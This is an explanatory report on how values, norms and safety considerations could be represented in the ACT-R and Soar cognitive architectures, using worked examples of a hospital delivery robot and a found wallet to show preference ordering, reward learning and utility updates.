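# Values and safe behaviour in cognitive architectures such as ACT-R and Soar

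## What are ACT-R and Soar, and what would count as values in them?

ACT-R and Soar are cognitive architectures, computer programs that are also theories of how a whole mind works. A cognitive architecture consists of a simulated mind's memories, processes and learning mechanisms, which stay the same whatever the mind is doing. To produce behaviour, it needs someone to add knowledge of a task. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed ACT-R (short for Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational) with many colleagues, mostly to explain and predict what people do. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar in the early 1980s, and it has mostly been used to build agents such as robots, simulated fighter pilots and opponents in computer games.

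These models and agents generally pursue goals that a programmer or instructor gave them. Whether they could also act on values, such as a standing evaluation of the safety of anyone nearby, depends partly on the architecture and partly on what counts as a value.

### Fixed machinery and added knowledge

Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares an architecture to a building, whose floors, rooms and doors stay fixed while tables, chairs and people come and go. The memory stores of a simulated mind and the form of their contents correspond to the rooms, and the contents themselves to the furniture. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, develop an older comparison with computer hardware and the programs that run on it. On their account, behaviour also depends on the person's goal, environment and knowledge.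 A perfect architecture would be invisible, because those three alone would determine behaviour. The architecture's own effects appear where it falls short, in slips of the tongue, forgotten facts and slow reactions.

Suppose a modeller wants to simulate, step by step, how someone rings the dentist. Working memory holds what the simulated person currently represents, here the goal of ringing the dentist and the phone on the table. Long-term memory consists of declarative memory, which stores facts such as the dentist's number, and procedural memory, which stores skills as production rules. These are if-then rules that fire when their conditions match what is in working memory. One rule might request the number from declarative memory if the goal is to ring someone and the number is not in working memory. Once the number arrives, that rule no longer matches, but another rule does, which presses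 the next digit if the number is in working memory and the phone is at hand. Each firing changes working memory and so determines which rules can match next.

In models of people, a single step of this kind takes about 50 milliseconds (Laird, 2021, *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*). Several actions are often possible at once, so the architecture needs a way to choose. ACT-R compares learned numbers called utilities. Soar uses numbers too, but its rules also produce preferences, which are statements that one action is better than another or that an action is unacceptable. Both systems learn from reward, a number representing how good an outcome was. Both also compile several steps into one new rule, so after enough calls the simulated person goes from the goal to the digits without looking up the number.

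*ACT-R* (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, 2019) describes how the cognitive scientist Dario Salvucci gave the architecture knowledge about lanes, other cars and turning, and connected its simulated eyes and hands to a driving simulator. With further knowledge about phones, the same system predicts how dialling affects driving. The knowledge listed in the paper covers how to drive and how to dial, but not whether the call is worth the risk to anybody on the road, and nothing in the architecture would add that consideration.

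A value would thus have to enter as either machinery or knowledge. Newell and colleagues count education and socialisation among the sources of a person's knowledge, so what a society teaches its members about right conduct would naturally enter as knowledge. Values that enter this way get no special treatment. Laird explains that processing in ACT-R and Soar depends, with few exceptions, on the form of the data and not on what the data are about, so a rule that protects a bystander goes through the same matching, selection and learning as a rule that stacks blocks.

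Values would be more robust if they were built into the architecture, because a built-in evaluation would operate in every task without anyone having to write it into each one. However, *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) acknowledges that standard Soar has no built-in intrinsic reward, so someone has to write rules to produce it. Laird's comparison of ACT-R and Soar also lists innate appraisals among the things both may lack. These are automatic assessments of a situation, often against the agent's own needs and goals, which psychologists regard as precursors of emotion.

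### From Newell's call to the Common Model

Psychologists usually study memory, perception and decision-making separately, although almost any complete task a person performs draws on all of them. Newell thought this carried a serious risk of error, and his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990) called for theories of the whole mind, with Soar as his own candidate. A 1989 chapter by Newell and colleagues listed ten requirements that human life places on the mind, including flexible behaviour, operation in real time, language, continual learning, a sense of self and the ability to live autonomously within a social community. Goals are prominent in the list, where "rational" behaviour means behaviour that serves them. Values are not included, except to the extent that living in a community requires them.

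Anderson's line of work began earlier and with a narrower aim. Ritter and colleagues trace it to a model of human associative memory that he published with Gordon Bower in 1973. The ACT theory of 1976 added procedural memory, an idea Anderson took from one of Newell's production systems, and by 1983 its successor ACT* was a general architecture. The "R", added in 1993, stands for rational analysis, a way of inferring mechanisms from behaviour. When several mechanisms could explain what people do, the theorist favours the one that would perform best in the environment people face. Later versions added simulated eyes and hands and predictions about which brain regions are active. Ritter and colleagues think that a simulation continues to reflect its origin, and that ACT-R is therefore strongest on memory.

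Soar began as an architecture for solving many kinds of problem by many methods. Researchers later added learning from reward, separate memories for general facts and past episodes, and a system for spatial and visual reasoning. Soar's largest application remains TacAir-Soar, a simulated military pilot of the 1990s with more than 8,000 rules.

The difference in aims is one of emphasis, since researchers have also run real-world agents on ACT-R and modelled people in Soar, but it affects what would count as success with values. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) points out that a system meant to think like a human should make the errors that people make. Reproducing human partiality would therefore be a success for an ACT-R model of moral judgement but a defect in a Soar robot.

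ACT-R and Soar are two of many cognitive architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimated that around three hundred exist. Their survey covers 84, each with a working implementation and, except for some recent projects, several peer-reviewed publications and at least one practical application. They counted 49 of the 84 as active at the time and found more than 900 practical projects. These counts are now ten years old, but their caution that an architecture is not the same as the agents built on it still applies. An agent may use only some of what the architecture offers, or have features that the architecture lacks, and publications often leave unclear which is which. A moral capacity in one Soar agent is therefore not evidence that Soar itself has it.

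In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, a long-standing ACT-R researcher, described what ACT-R, Soar and a third architecture, Sigma, have in common. They called this a standard model of the mind, and it is now known as the Common Model of Cognition. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) describes the current model as having five components: a central working memory, a procedural long-term memory, a declarative long-term memory, perception and motor control. The model also includes sixteen assumptions about how these parts operate. None of the five components is a store of needs, norms or values.

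How much that absence means is debatable. The page for the *2017 Symposium* (2017) on the model warned that a gap often reflects a lack of consensus, not a judgement that the missing thing is unimportant. On emotion, for example, *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (2024) calls the model "radically incomplete" and suggests two new modules, one for emotion and one for metacognitive assessment, but presents them as a proposal on which the community has yet to agree. *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition* (Laird, Lebiere and colleagues, 2025) would add the ability to reason about one's own cognition, which an agent would need to notice that its evaluations had shifted.

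Bello and Bringsjord criticise this consensus in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, questioning the standard of evidence by which agreement among architectures counts as convergence on the truth. The history gives their doubt some support, because ACT took its procedural memory from Newell's work and Newell also helped create Soar. Similarity between architectures with shared origins is weaker evidence about the mind than similarity between independent ones would be. The similarity is still useful here, because a finding about where values can enter one of the two systems will often apply to the other.

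### Goal, preference, drive, norm and value

A delivery robot carrying a parcel down a hospital corridor comes upon an injured person on the floor. Several things inside the robot could affect what it does next, and the literature on cognitive architectures does not always distinguish them.

The robot's goal is to get the parcel to a certain room. A goal describes a condition to bring about and, for Newell and colleagues, also includes a commitment to act accordingly. This goal is achieved once the parcel is in the room, and it includes nothing about the injured person.

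In Soar, a preference is a statement that a rule produces about one candidate action (an "operator") in the present situation, for example that going round by the lift is better than waiting. This is much narrower than the everyday meaning of the word. The preference disappears when the situation changes so that the rule no longer matches. Preferences can be based on a value or equally on a wish for a shorter route.

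A drive is a standing need that varies in strength and sets goals. A robot's need for electricity could be one, growing as the battery runs down until it sends the robot to its charging point, whether or not it has a parcel to deliver. ACT-R and Soar don't include drives as standard, but another architecture, Clarion, has what Langley describes as low-level drives that modulate behaviour. Drives are close to values, since a designer could define a drive for fairness or the well-being of others as well as one for electricity.

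Norms come from outside the task, from law, custom or morality. The hospital may require anyone who finds an injured person to call a nurse, and it may forbid robots to block a fire door. A robot can represent a norm as a hard constraint, which rules an action out, or as a soft constraint, which only makes the action less preferred. A robot can follow the rule about calling a nurse without evaluating injuries themselves, and such a robot would stop calling if the hospital dropped the rule.

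The value would be the evaluation that harm to a person is bad. It doesn't describe an end state or prescribe a particular action. It would still affect the robot's behaviour after the parcel arrives, whether the robot is returning with an empty tray or mopping the floor on another night.

These are hard to tell apart in practice because they can all produce the same act. Laird describes a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward when no obstacle blocks the path. The proposal lapses as soon as an object comes within range, so the robot would stop for an injured person exactly as it would for a laundry basket. The only way to find out which of these a robot has is to change the circumstances and see what else changes.

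Rosie, a Soar agent that learns tasks from instructions in restricted English, is a real example of this difficulty. It has learned to make deliveries with a mobile robot and, in simulation, to patrol rooms, tidying up and raising an alarm if there is a fire. Laird describes the alarm as part of the patrol that an instructor taught. It looks like concern for whoever is in the building, but nothing in his description suggests that Rosie would sound it during a delivery.

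### Four tests for a value

The following four tests are this report's own and not an established standard in the field.

1. The evaluation changes a choice. In the same situation, the agent with the evaluation does something different from the agent without it.
2. It does so across tasks, without anybody rewriting it for each one.
3. When it conflicts with the agent's goal, the agent weighs the one against the other.
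4. It goes on guiding choice after the agent has learned, and in conditions for which nobody prepared it.

Even the weakest requirement, that a choice should change, excludes a statement that is stored but never used. A programmer can put the statement that injuries are bad into a robot's declarative memory, but if no rule ever retrieves it, the robot behaves as before. The robot must also recognise an injury. In his 2022 assessment of Soar, Laird gave it a plain "no" for core and commonsense knowledge, and left open whether the fault lies in the architecture or in the knowledge people have put into it. An agent may fail to help an injured person because it has no suitable evaluation or because it mistakes the person for a heap of blankets. An experiment that does not separate these two cases provides little evidence about values.

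A value differs from a well-written task in that it applies across many tasks. This generality is also the easiest thing to overclaim. Laird admits that researchers tend to assume that a capability that works in a few tasks works in all of them, and that a harsher grader would mark many of Soar's successes down to "partial". He is discussing capabilities such as learning and metacognition, but his point applies at least as strongly to moral capabilities, which researchers usually test on only a few tasks.

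Conflict is the most revealing of the four conditions. If helping doesn't interfere with the robot's goal, we learn little from seeing it help, because a tie-breaking rule would produce the same behaviour. Suppose that in one case the parcel contains blood for an operation and the person on the floor has a grazed knee, while in another the parcel contains stationery and the person is unconscious. An agent that weighs helping against its goal should act differently in the two cases. A hard constraint that the robot must always stop for an injured person may well be the safer design, but it meets the condition only in part, because it overrides the goal regardless of the stakes.

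Values also need to last as the system learns. ACT-R and Soar both change with experience, partly by replacing slow deliberation with a single fast rule. If the robot's regard for the injured person came in during deliberation, the new rule has to preserve it. Programmers often write the rules that produce reward for the task at hand. Laird calls this convenient and flexible but problematic for novel tasks, which need new reward rules. A robot whose reward rules cover only patients in corridors may have no reward to guide it in a car park.

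The tests measure the role an evaluation plays in choosing, not whether the agent understands or feels anything. This may make them seem too easy, because a route planner that penalises passing close to people could satisfy the first three, and few would say it has values in any rich sense. The tests may also seem too hard, since many people give way under pressure and we do not conclude that they never had values. Durability is therefore best treated as a matter of degree, based on how much change the evaluation withstands.

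The four tests can establish whether an agent has values, but not whether those values are good or the ones people want it to have. A robot that consistently ranked delivering parcels on time above human life, in every task and after years of learning, would pass all four. Safe behaviour is a separate question again, because a robot with sound rules against collision may hurt nobody without evaluating harm at all.

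### Moor's implicit and explicit ethical agents

In a 2006 article on machine ethics, the philosopher James Moor offered a better-known way of sorting machines, with four classes. The first contains machines whose use merely has ethical consequences. Implicit ethical agents, such as a cash machine that pays out the correct sum or an aircraft's autopilot, avoid unethical outcomes because their designers constrained them to do so, without representing anything ethical themselves. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical considerations and work out from them what to do. Full ethical agents would have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that we ordinarily attribute to adult humans.

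Laird's robot that halts before any obstacle is an implicit agent when the obstacle is a person. A Soar robot comes closer to an explicit one if its working memory contains the fact that someone has been hurt and its rules compare possible actions by what they would do for that person. The architecture also affects whether an agent counts as implicit or explicit. Laird explains that in ACT-R and Soar, the numbers that learning attaches to rules lie behind a "wall", so the agent's own rules can neither read nor directly alter them. An agent that had learned from reward to stop for injured people would store that lesson in those numbers, so Moor would presumably class it as implicit. It could still change its choices in the right way, and even give up a delivery when enough was at stake.

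Moor's distinction is about how a machine represents ethics, while the four tests are about how an evaluation affects choices over time. An explicit agent has an advantage when goals and values conflict, because it can compare reasons it represents explicitly. But its values are not necessarily more durable. A robot might reason faultlessly about injured patients in one hospital but then be given a task in another where its ethical rules never match.

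## How does Soar choose its actions, and where can a value enter?

Soar acts by selecting one operator at a time. Operators include physical actions, such as driving down a corridor, and mental steps, such as retrieving a map from memory. Laird explains that every matching rule in Soar fires and contributes knowledge to the decision. In many other rule-based systems, choosing an action means choosing which rule to fire. Soar's approach suits values because someone who knows about patients' sleep can add a rule that counts against noisy routes, and it will affect deliveries even if whoever wrote the delivery rules never thought about sleep.

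### The decision cycle

The Soar manual divides the process into cycles of five phases.

1. Input: new data from the sensors enter working memory.
2. Proposal: rules interpret the data, propose operators and compare them. This continues until no rule newly matches or stops matching.
3. Decision: a fixed procedure selects one operator. If the preferences do not settle the choice, Soar has reached an impasse and opens a subproblem, called a substate.
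4. Application: rules that match the selected operator carry it out, for example by writing a motor command into working memory.
5. Output: Soar sends the commands to the motors or to a simulator.

If proposals or preferences change during the application phase in a way that would lead to a different choice, Soar immediately drops the current operator and selects another in the next decision phase. A robot crossing a ward can therefore abandon its route as soon as a rule detects sleeping patients. Unlike preferences, however, the changes that application rules make do not lapse, so a motor command already in working memory stays there until a rule removes it. The programmer must also write that rule if the robot is to stop halfway.

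### From preferences to a choice

The decision procedure goes through the preferences in eight steps, always in the same order.

| Step | Preference | What Soar does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Require | Selects the operator immediately if it is the only required one and no rule prohibits it |
| 2 | Acceptable | Collects every operator that a rule has put forward as a candidate |
| 3 | Prohibit | Removes the operator, whatever else speaks for it |
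| 4 | Reject | Removes the operator from the candidates |
| 5 | Better, worse | Removes any candidate that is worse than another candidate |
| 6 | Best | Keeps only the "best" candidates, if there are any |
| 7 | Worst | Removes the "worst" candidates, unless all of them are |
| 8 | Indifferent | Picks among the remaining candidates, at random or with the help of numbers, if rules have declared them all indifferent |

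The order affects how a value can be written into the system. Soar stops as soon as a single candidate remains after the fourth step, so a "worst" preference cannot prevent an action that has no competitor. If the corridor is blocked and nobody has written a rule that proposes waiting, the robot goes through the ward even though a rule gives that option a "worst" preference.

Prohibiting and rejecting both remove an operator, but the first step checks only for prohibitions. Soar therefore selects a required operator even if another rule rejects it. Any rule that required a dangerous action would override a safety rule that only rejected it.

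The manual defines both "require" and "prohibit" in terms of the goal. A prohibited operator is one that the agent cannot select if it is to achieve the goal. But a programmer can just as well prohibit an operator for the patients' sake.

### A ward, a corridor and waiting

The delivery robot now has three candidates. Rules have given the route through the ward an expected reward of 0.9, the corridor 0.6 and waiting 0.1. In this example, the robot selects greedily, meaning it always takes the highest number, so it goes through the ward. Soar's default, according to the manual chapter *Reinforcement Learning*, is a softmax policy, in which a higher number only makes an operator more likely to be chosen.

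If a programmer adds a rule that prohibits entering a ward at night, Soar removes the ward route in the third step. It uses the numbers only in the eighth, so the corridor wins with 0.6, and would do so even if the ward's number were 900. If another rule rejects the corridor because a bed is blocking it, waiting is the only candidate left, and Soar selects it without using its number.

Laird sees this order as a safety advantage. Learned numbers affect the choice only when the other preferences don't settle it, so a designer does not have to rely on trial and error to keep a robot out of danger. Rules that always avoid collisions, for example, are usually easy to include during development. His argument is based on the design rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the relevant rule matches. If the hospital has moved patients into a former storeroom that the robot's map still labels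 as a storeroom, the rule doesn't produce the prohibition and the 0.9 determines the choice. No impasse occurs, because the three candidates have numbers. The architecture can't notice the mistake by itself because, according to the Soar manual, the names in working memory have no meaning to it.

The prohibition also leaves no room for weighing one consideration against another. Numbers allow this because Soar can add up those that several rules give to one operator. A rule that subtracts 0.5 from any route past sleeping patients lowers the ward route to 0.4, and the robot takes the corridor. If the parcel contains blood for an operation, another rule might add 0.4 to the faster route, which raises the ward route to 0.8, and the robot chooses it again. This robot would weigh patients' sleep against the urgency of the delivery, as the test of conflict between a value and a goal requires. However,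 a large enough number in favour of the ward route can always outweigh the penalty for disturbing patients.

### When the preferences do not settle the choice

The manual lists four kinds of impasse. A tie occurs when Soar has two or more candidate operators and no basis for choosing among them. A conflict occurs when one rule ranks operator A above operator B and another ranks B above A. A no-change impasse occurs when no operator is available, or when Soar has selected one but cannot carry it out directly. A constraint failure occurs when rules require two different operators, or both require and prohibit the same one.

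The last case is the closest Soar comes to a moral dilemma. One rule might require the ward route because a doctor has ordered it, while an infection-control rule prohibits it. Soar does not rank the two rules. Further preferences produced in the substate can settle a tie, but they cannot resolve a constraint failure. One of the conflicting rules must stop matching. The robot might ask the doctor, learn that the order has lapsed and delete it from working memory. If nobody has given the robot knowledge of how to resolve the conflict, it selects neither route, and standing still can also cause harm in a hospital.

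The manual also suggests preventing these impasses by writing rules that require and prohibit less often. For a robot with duties, the programmer would then decide in advance which duty comes first.

Values can influence a choice in more ways in a substate than in a single rule, because Soar doesn't restrict the kind of reasoning done there. The robot can simulate taking each route, estimate how many patients would wake up, and prefer the route that disturbs the fewest. Laird adds that substates have no direct access to the motors. All their actions in the world go through the topmost state, so that rules there can monitor them. A designer can therefore check every action for possible harm in one place.

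But the robot deliberates about its route only if an impasse arises, and that depends on how the programmer wrote the proposals. A Soar tutorial warns that an indifferent preference should mean the programmer knows that one operator is no better than another, not that the programmer doesn't know which is best. Once the student removes these preferences from the example program, Soar opens a substate in which it can plan. Numeric preferences also prevent the impasse, because each includes an indifferent preference. A robot with a numeric preference for each of the ward, the corridor and waiting will never stop to compare their effects on patients, however poor the numbers are.

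### What chunking keeps of a value

When a substate produces a result, Soar can learn from it by chunking. It traces back through the rules that led to the result and collects every element of the original situation that those rules tested. These elements become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces specific names with variables so the rule can match in similar situations.

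If the robot has worked out that the ward route would wake patients, the new rule might be to prefer, at night, a route that avoids occupied wards over one that passes through one. The next time it faces such a choice, this rule fires immediately and no impasse arises. The patients still benefit, but the rule contains only the preference, not the concern for their sleep that led to it. If a programmer later changes how the substate evaluates noise, the robot will still prefer the corridor in these situations, because the learned rule prevents the deliberation that would have used the new evaluation.

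Laird reports that a recent redesign of chunking ensures that new rules are correct relative to the reasoning in the substate. The rules therefore preserve the evaluations made there, whether good or bad. The manual still describes cases in which a learned rule is too general and applies an evaluation to situations that the original reasoning doesn't justify. Soar does not chunk when the decisions in the substate depend on numeric preferences, since the same reasoning might not produce the same result again. A value that enters deliberation through these preferences therefore doesn't become a fast rule.

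### Numbers learned from reward

Soar can also learn the numbers themselves. Reinforcement learning adjusts the number of an operator after the agent has tried it, and the default method, called Sarsa, calculates the change as follows:

δ = α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here, s is the situation and a is the operator the agent selected in it. Q(s, a) is that operator's current number, r is the reward that followed, and Q(s′, a′) is the number of the next operator the agent selected. The discount rate γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α determines how much a single experience changes the number. Q-learning, an alternative method, uses the highest number among the next candidates instead of the number of the one the agent chose. The Soar command reference lists defaults of 0.3 for α and 0.9 for γ, and learning is off by default.

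Without the prohibition or the deduction for noise, the robot drives through the ward, delivers the parcel and receives a reward of 1.0. Its next operator has the number 0.5. If a single rule supplies the ward's number, the change is 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.45 − 0.9) = 0.165, and the number rises from 0.9 to 1.065. Now suppose a second rule assigns a reward of −2.0 whenever a patient wakes up, and one does. The total reward is −1.0, the change is 0.3 × (−1.0 + 0.45 − 0.9) = −0.435, and the number falls to 0.465, so the greedy robot will take the corridor next time. The event and the architecture are the same in both cases, and only the rule about waking patients reverses what the robot learns. Unlike the prohibition, this rule changes the robot's choice only after a patient has woken up.

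Learning can also undo a value that a programmer has expressed as a number. Soar adjusts rules that test for a proposed operator and do nothing except give it one constant number. The deduction of 0.5 for passing sleeping patients could easily be such a rule. On a day when the corridor is closed, the robot takes the ward route at 0.4, because waiting has only 0.1. It delivers the parcel and receives 1.0, and no rule penalises the noise. The change is 0.3 × (1.0 + 0.45 − 0.4) = 0.315, which Soar divides equally between the rule with 0.9 and the rule with −0.5. The ward route now has a total of 0.715, and the robot prefers it to the corridor even after the corridor reopens. A single uneventful trip is enough because learning moves the total towards the reward the agent receives, regardless of why someone wrote the deduction. For the concern for patients to last, it has to be part of the reward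 as well, or be expressed as a preference that Soar applies before the numbers.

### Who writes the reward

In Soar, the reward is a number in working memory, in a structure called the reward-link. According to Soar's chapter on learning, the environment does not modify this structure directly. If a simulator or a nurse sends the robot a reward signal, one of the robot's own rules has to copy it there. This differs from many descriptions of reinforcement learning, in which the environment supplies the reward. In one Soar tutorial, an agent goes either left or right. The program contains a reward value for each direction, and a rule copies the value for the chosen direction to the reward-link.

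Whoever writes these rules decides what the agent will learn to pursue. A nurse's complaint affects learning only if a rule turns it into a negative reward. Despite Laird's "wall" between an agent's rules and its learned numbers, the rules can affect those numbers by writing the reward that changes them. Chunking can produce new rules that draw conclusions about the situation, and one of those conclusions could be a reward, so an agent could in principle come to reward itself for something its programmer never intended.

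How faithfully a reward represents a value depends partly on how Soar counts rewards. Soar adds up all the rewards it finds, so 1.0 from one source and −0.2 from another become 0.8. A programmer may label the first "delivery" and the second "patients", but the labels don't affect learning, and enough deliveries will outweigh any amount of lost sleep. Soar also keeps no record of which rewards it has already counted. If a rule leaves a penalty in place for five cycles, Soar counts it five times, giving the harm more weight than anyone intended.

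Every substate also has its own reward-link, and rewards in one state do not affect operators selected in another. If the robot selects "deliver the parcel" in the topmost state and chooses between the ward and the corridor in a substate, a penalty in the topmost state would teach it that delivering parcels is less rewarding, but not that it should avoid the ward. The programmer has to place the penalty in the state where the robot makes the relevant choice.

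### Appraisals as an intrinsic reward

Designers would not need to write a separate reward for every task if the agent could evaluate events in general terms. An experimental version of Soar attempts this with automatic appraisals. Marinier, Laird and Lewis (2009), in *A computational unification of cognitive behavior and emotion*, used psychologist Klaus Scherer's theory of emotion, which has sixteen dimensions of appraisal. Their model computes eleven of them: how sudden, unpredictable and pleasant an event is, whether it is relevant and conducive to the goal, how probable the predicted outcome was, and how far reality differs from it. The others are who or what caused the event, the motive behind it, and how much control and power the agent has.

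The five omitted dimensions include the two that Scherer groups under normative significance, which are whether an event fits the agent's own standards and whether it fits external ones. In his theory, these help to distinguish guilt, shame and pride. The model therefore leaves out the appraisals that would most directly show that a value had been violated.

The model combines the numerical appraisals into an intensity between 0 and 1:

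I = [ (1 − OP)(1 − DE) + OP × DE ] × A

OP is the probability the agent assigned to its prediction, DE is the discrepancy between prediction and reality, and A averages the strength of the other numerical appraisals. The part in square brackets measures surprise. It equals 0 when a prediction the agent was certain of comes true, and 1 when such a prediction fails. Conduciveness determines whether the feeling is positive or negative. The agent also has a mood, which moves 10 per cent of the way towards the current emotion in each cycle and otherwise fades by 1 per cent. The agent's feeling combines the emotion and the mood.

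This formula is plausible for emotion but would measure harm poorly. If a robot was certain that it would wake a patient, and it did, the surprise would be 0, and so would the intensity of its emotion once it had confirmed the prediction. A reward based on that emotion would penalise accidents but not harm that the robot fully expected to cause.

Marinier and colleagues tested the model in Eaters, a simple game similar to Pac-Man. The agent has to reach a given place in a maze but sees only the four squares next to it. The researchers gave it a dislike of walls, because walls only get in its way. When it cannot move closer to its destination, it creates a subtask to get round the obstacle. During a subtask, it may give up if its feeling is negative, and the probability of giving up rises steeply with the intensity of that feeling.

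The agent ran 1,000 trials in each of five mazes. In the first four, the destination was 44 moves away, and in the fifth the agent could not reach it at all. The first two mazes required no subtasks, so the agent never gave up in them. The third required one subtask and the fourth required four, and in both the agent sometimes abandoned a maze it could have solved. In the impossible maze it gave up slightly sooner than in its failed attempts at the fourth, and this was the only maze where its negative feelings outweighed its positive ones. The feelings therefore influenced behaviour in a sensible direction. But there were no human data and no comparable system to measure the agent against, and the paper concedes that ordinary programming without emotions could also have determined when the agent should quit.

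These trials involve no learning from reward. Laird cites the paper for the use of appraisals as intrinsic reward, but for the learning the paper refers to earlier work, including Marinier's doctoral thesis, *A Computational Unification of Cognitive Control, Emotion, and Learning* (2008), which uses emotion as an intrinsic motivation for reinforcement learning. The model in the 2009 paper produces a signal suitable for such learning, a feeling with an intensity and a positive or negative direction, but the maze results cannot show whether learning from it improves an agent's choices.

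Even successful learning would leave the question of values open. In the mazes, the agent's feelings reflect its progress, its surprises and its appraisal of walls as unpleasant. A delivery robot with the same appraisals would have a positive feeling about a fast trip through the ward unless someone wrote an appraisal that took the patients into account.

### A rule about harm for every task

The most promising way to give a Soar agent a value that applies across tasks is through rules that draw conclusions about the situation for other rules to use, rather than proposing or evaluating operators themselves. In Laird's example, such a rule marks an object as close enough to pick up if it is no more than eight inches away. Similar rules could mark any proposed operator that is likely to hurt someone, and a single additional rule could then prohibit every operator with that mark, or subtract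 from its number.

That one rule would apply to deliveries, mopping and tasks nobody has thought of yet. Assigning the marks would be the hard part, because the robot needs to know that a wet floor can make people slip before it can mark mopping at visiting time as harmful, and every new task brings new operators whose effects someone has to describe. An instructor could supply some of this knowledge, and the robot could work out some in substates and store the results by chunking.

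Soar guarantees that the rule about harm fires whenever its conditions match, and that a prohibition is applied before any learned numeric preference. It also provides the substate in which an agent can compare consequences and the reward-link through which it can learn from them. The programmer has to decide what counts as harm, how the robot recognises it, how heavily to weigh it against a delivery, and which rule takes priority when two duties conflict.

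## How does ACT-R choose its actions, and what has it modelled of motivation?

ACT-R carries out one production rule at a time. When several rules match the situation, it fires the one with the highest utility at that moment. A matching rule that is not chosen has no effect on that step, whereas in Soar a rule about patients' sleep can influence the choice between two routes without carrying out either. A value can therefore change what an ACT-R agent does only through the rules' conditions or their utilities.

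### Buffers and matching

Suppose someone finds a wallet on the pavement. ACT-R represents the finder's situation in a small, fixed set of buffers, each of which holds one chunk, a bundle of labelled facts. According to Laird, an agent that deals with the outside world has buffers for perception, movement, retrieval from declarative memory, the goal and "imaginal" content. The goal buffer tracks the state of the task, and the imaginal buffer holds the task's context. Here the visual buffer holds the wallet, and the goal buffer holds the goal of dealing with it. Two rules match, one that returns the wallet and one that keeps it.

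Rules can test only what is in the buffers. The finder may know that the owner is a neighbour who is short of money, but this fact sits in declarative memory and cannot affect the choice until a rule requests it. Whether and how fast it arrives depends on its activation. Yang (2023), in *The Cost of Decision-Making*, gives the basic level of activation as

B = ln ( Σ t_j^−d )

where t_j is the time since the j-th use of the fact and d is the rate of decay. Noise and the current context also contribute to activation. Retrieval time falls exponentially as activation rises, and if activation is too low, retrieval will probably fail. With a decay rate of 0.5 and everything else equal, a fact that the finder used once, 10,000 seconds ago, takes ten times as long to retrieve as one used once, 100 seconds ago. Moral considerations that someone rarely thinks about are therefore slow to influence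 a decision, if they influence it at all.

Failing to use relevant knowledge would be a defect in Soar but need not be one in ACT-R. Taatgen and Anderson explain in *Constraints in Cognitive architectures* that Soar's standard of rationality is to use all available knowledge to reach the goal, whereas ACT-R's is to be well adapted to the environment. An ACT-R model can rationally leave out some of what it knows if using all of it takes too much time or effort. A finder who keeps the wallet without thinking of the owner could meet ACT-R's standard.

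### Utility, noise and reward

After a reward, ACT-R updates the utility U of each rule that has fired since the previous reward:

U(n) = U(n−1) + α [ R(n) − U(n−1) ]

As in Soar, α is the learning rate. R(n), the effective reward, is the reward delivered minus the number of seconds since the rule fired. Soar's default method also uses the next operator's number, whereas ACT-R passes a single reward back along the whole chain of rules. The earliest rules receive the least because they fired longest before the reward.

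When rules compete, ACT-R adds random noise to their utilities. Without noise, as Anderson, Lebiere and Lovett, in *Performance*, point out, the simulated person would always choose the rule with the highest value first. The probability of choosing rule i is approximately

P(i) = e^(U_i / √2s) / Σ_j e^(U_j / √2s)

where s sets the amount of noise and the sum covers all the competing rules.

If "return the wallet" has a utility of 8, "keep it" has 6, and s is 1, the finder returns the wallet about 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose keeping a wallet always brings an effective reward of 10, the learning rate is 0.2, and the utility of returning stays at 8.

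| Wallets kept so far | Utility of "keep it" | Chance of returning the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 80% |
| 1 | 6.8 | 70% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 60% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 51% |
| 4 | 8.4 | 44% |

The finder returns most wallets at first, so it would take about thirteen finds on average for the finder to keep four. After that, the finder would be more likely to keep a wallet than to return it.

The modeller chose the reward of 10. If the modeller had instead assumed that keeping a wallet causes guilt, and set the effective reward to −5, keeping one wallet would have lowered the utility of "keep it" to 3.8, and the finder would have returned the next wallet 95 per cent of the time.

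The deduction for time puts honesty at a disadvantage when it takes longer. Pocketing the money might bring a reward of 12 after two seconds, for an effective reward of 10. If returning the wallet involves a five-minute walk, the reward at the owner's door has to be 308 to keep the utility of that rule at 8. A modeller can choose such a number, but the modeller has then judged that honesty is worth the walk.

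ACT-R has no equivalent of Soar's prohibitions, which let one rule veto an action that another proposes. At this level of noise, returning the wallet would need a utility almost 10 points higher than keeping it to reduce theft to one wallet in a thousand. To rule out theft altogether, the modeller has to restrict the conditions of the "keep it" rule, for example so that it matches only if there is no name in the wallet. Every other rule that could lead to taking someone's property would need a similar condition.

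### Memories and habits

Experience can also change choices in ACT-R without changing any utility. In instance-based learning, the agent stores past episodes in declarative memory and retrieves one relevant to the present case. Someone might return a wallet because they remember how relieved the last owner was, even if returning wallets has never earned them a reward.

Yang's dissertation suggests that people differ in how much they rely on the two mechanisms. She fitted a memory-based and a reward-based model to the choices of each of 200 people who had guessed whether a hidden number was above or below five. The experimenters had fixed the wins and losses in advance, so neither mechanism could earn more than the other. The memory-based model tended to fit people with stronger connections between brain regions involved in memory, and the reward-based model tended to fit those with stronger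 connections between regions for movement and habit. The task was about money, so the results do not show which mechanism people use for moral choices, but they suggest that two equally honest people could be honest for different reasons, and that changing the reward might affect one more than the other.

Practice can turn memories into habits, because ACT-R compiles repeated steps into one rule. A finder who has often looked up the owner's address will eventually set off for number 12 without retrieving it. But the older rules remain and compete with the new one through their utilities. If the owner moves and the trips to number 12 stop earning a reward, the finder may go back to retrieving the address.

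### When goals had a value

Earlier versions of ACT-R chose between rules on a different basis:

U = PG − C

P is the probability that the rule will lead to the goal, G is the value of the goal, and C is the cost. ACT-R measures both value and cost in time. *Introduction to ACT R*, a set of course notes, gives P as the proportion of past attempts that succeeded and C as the average time per attempt.

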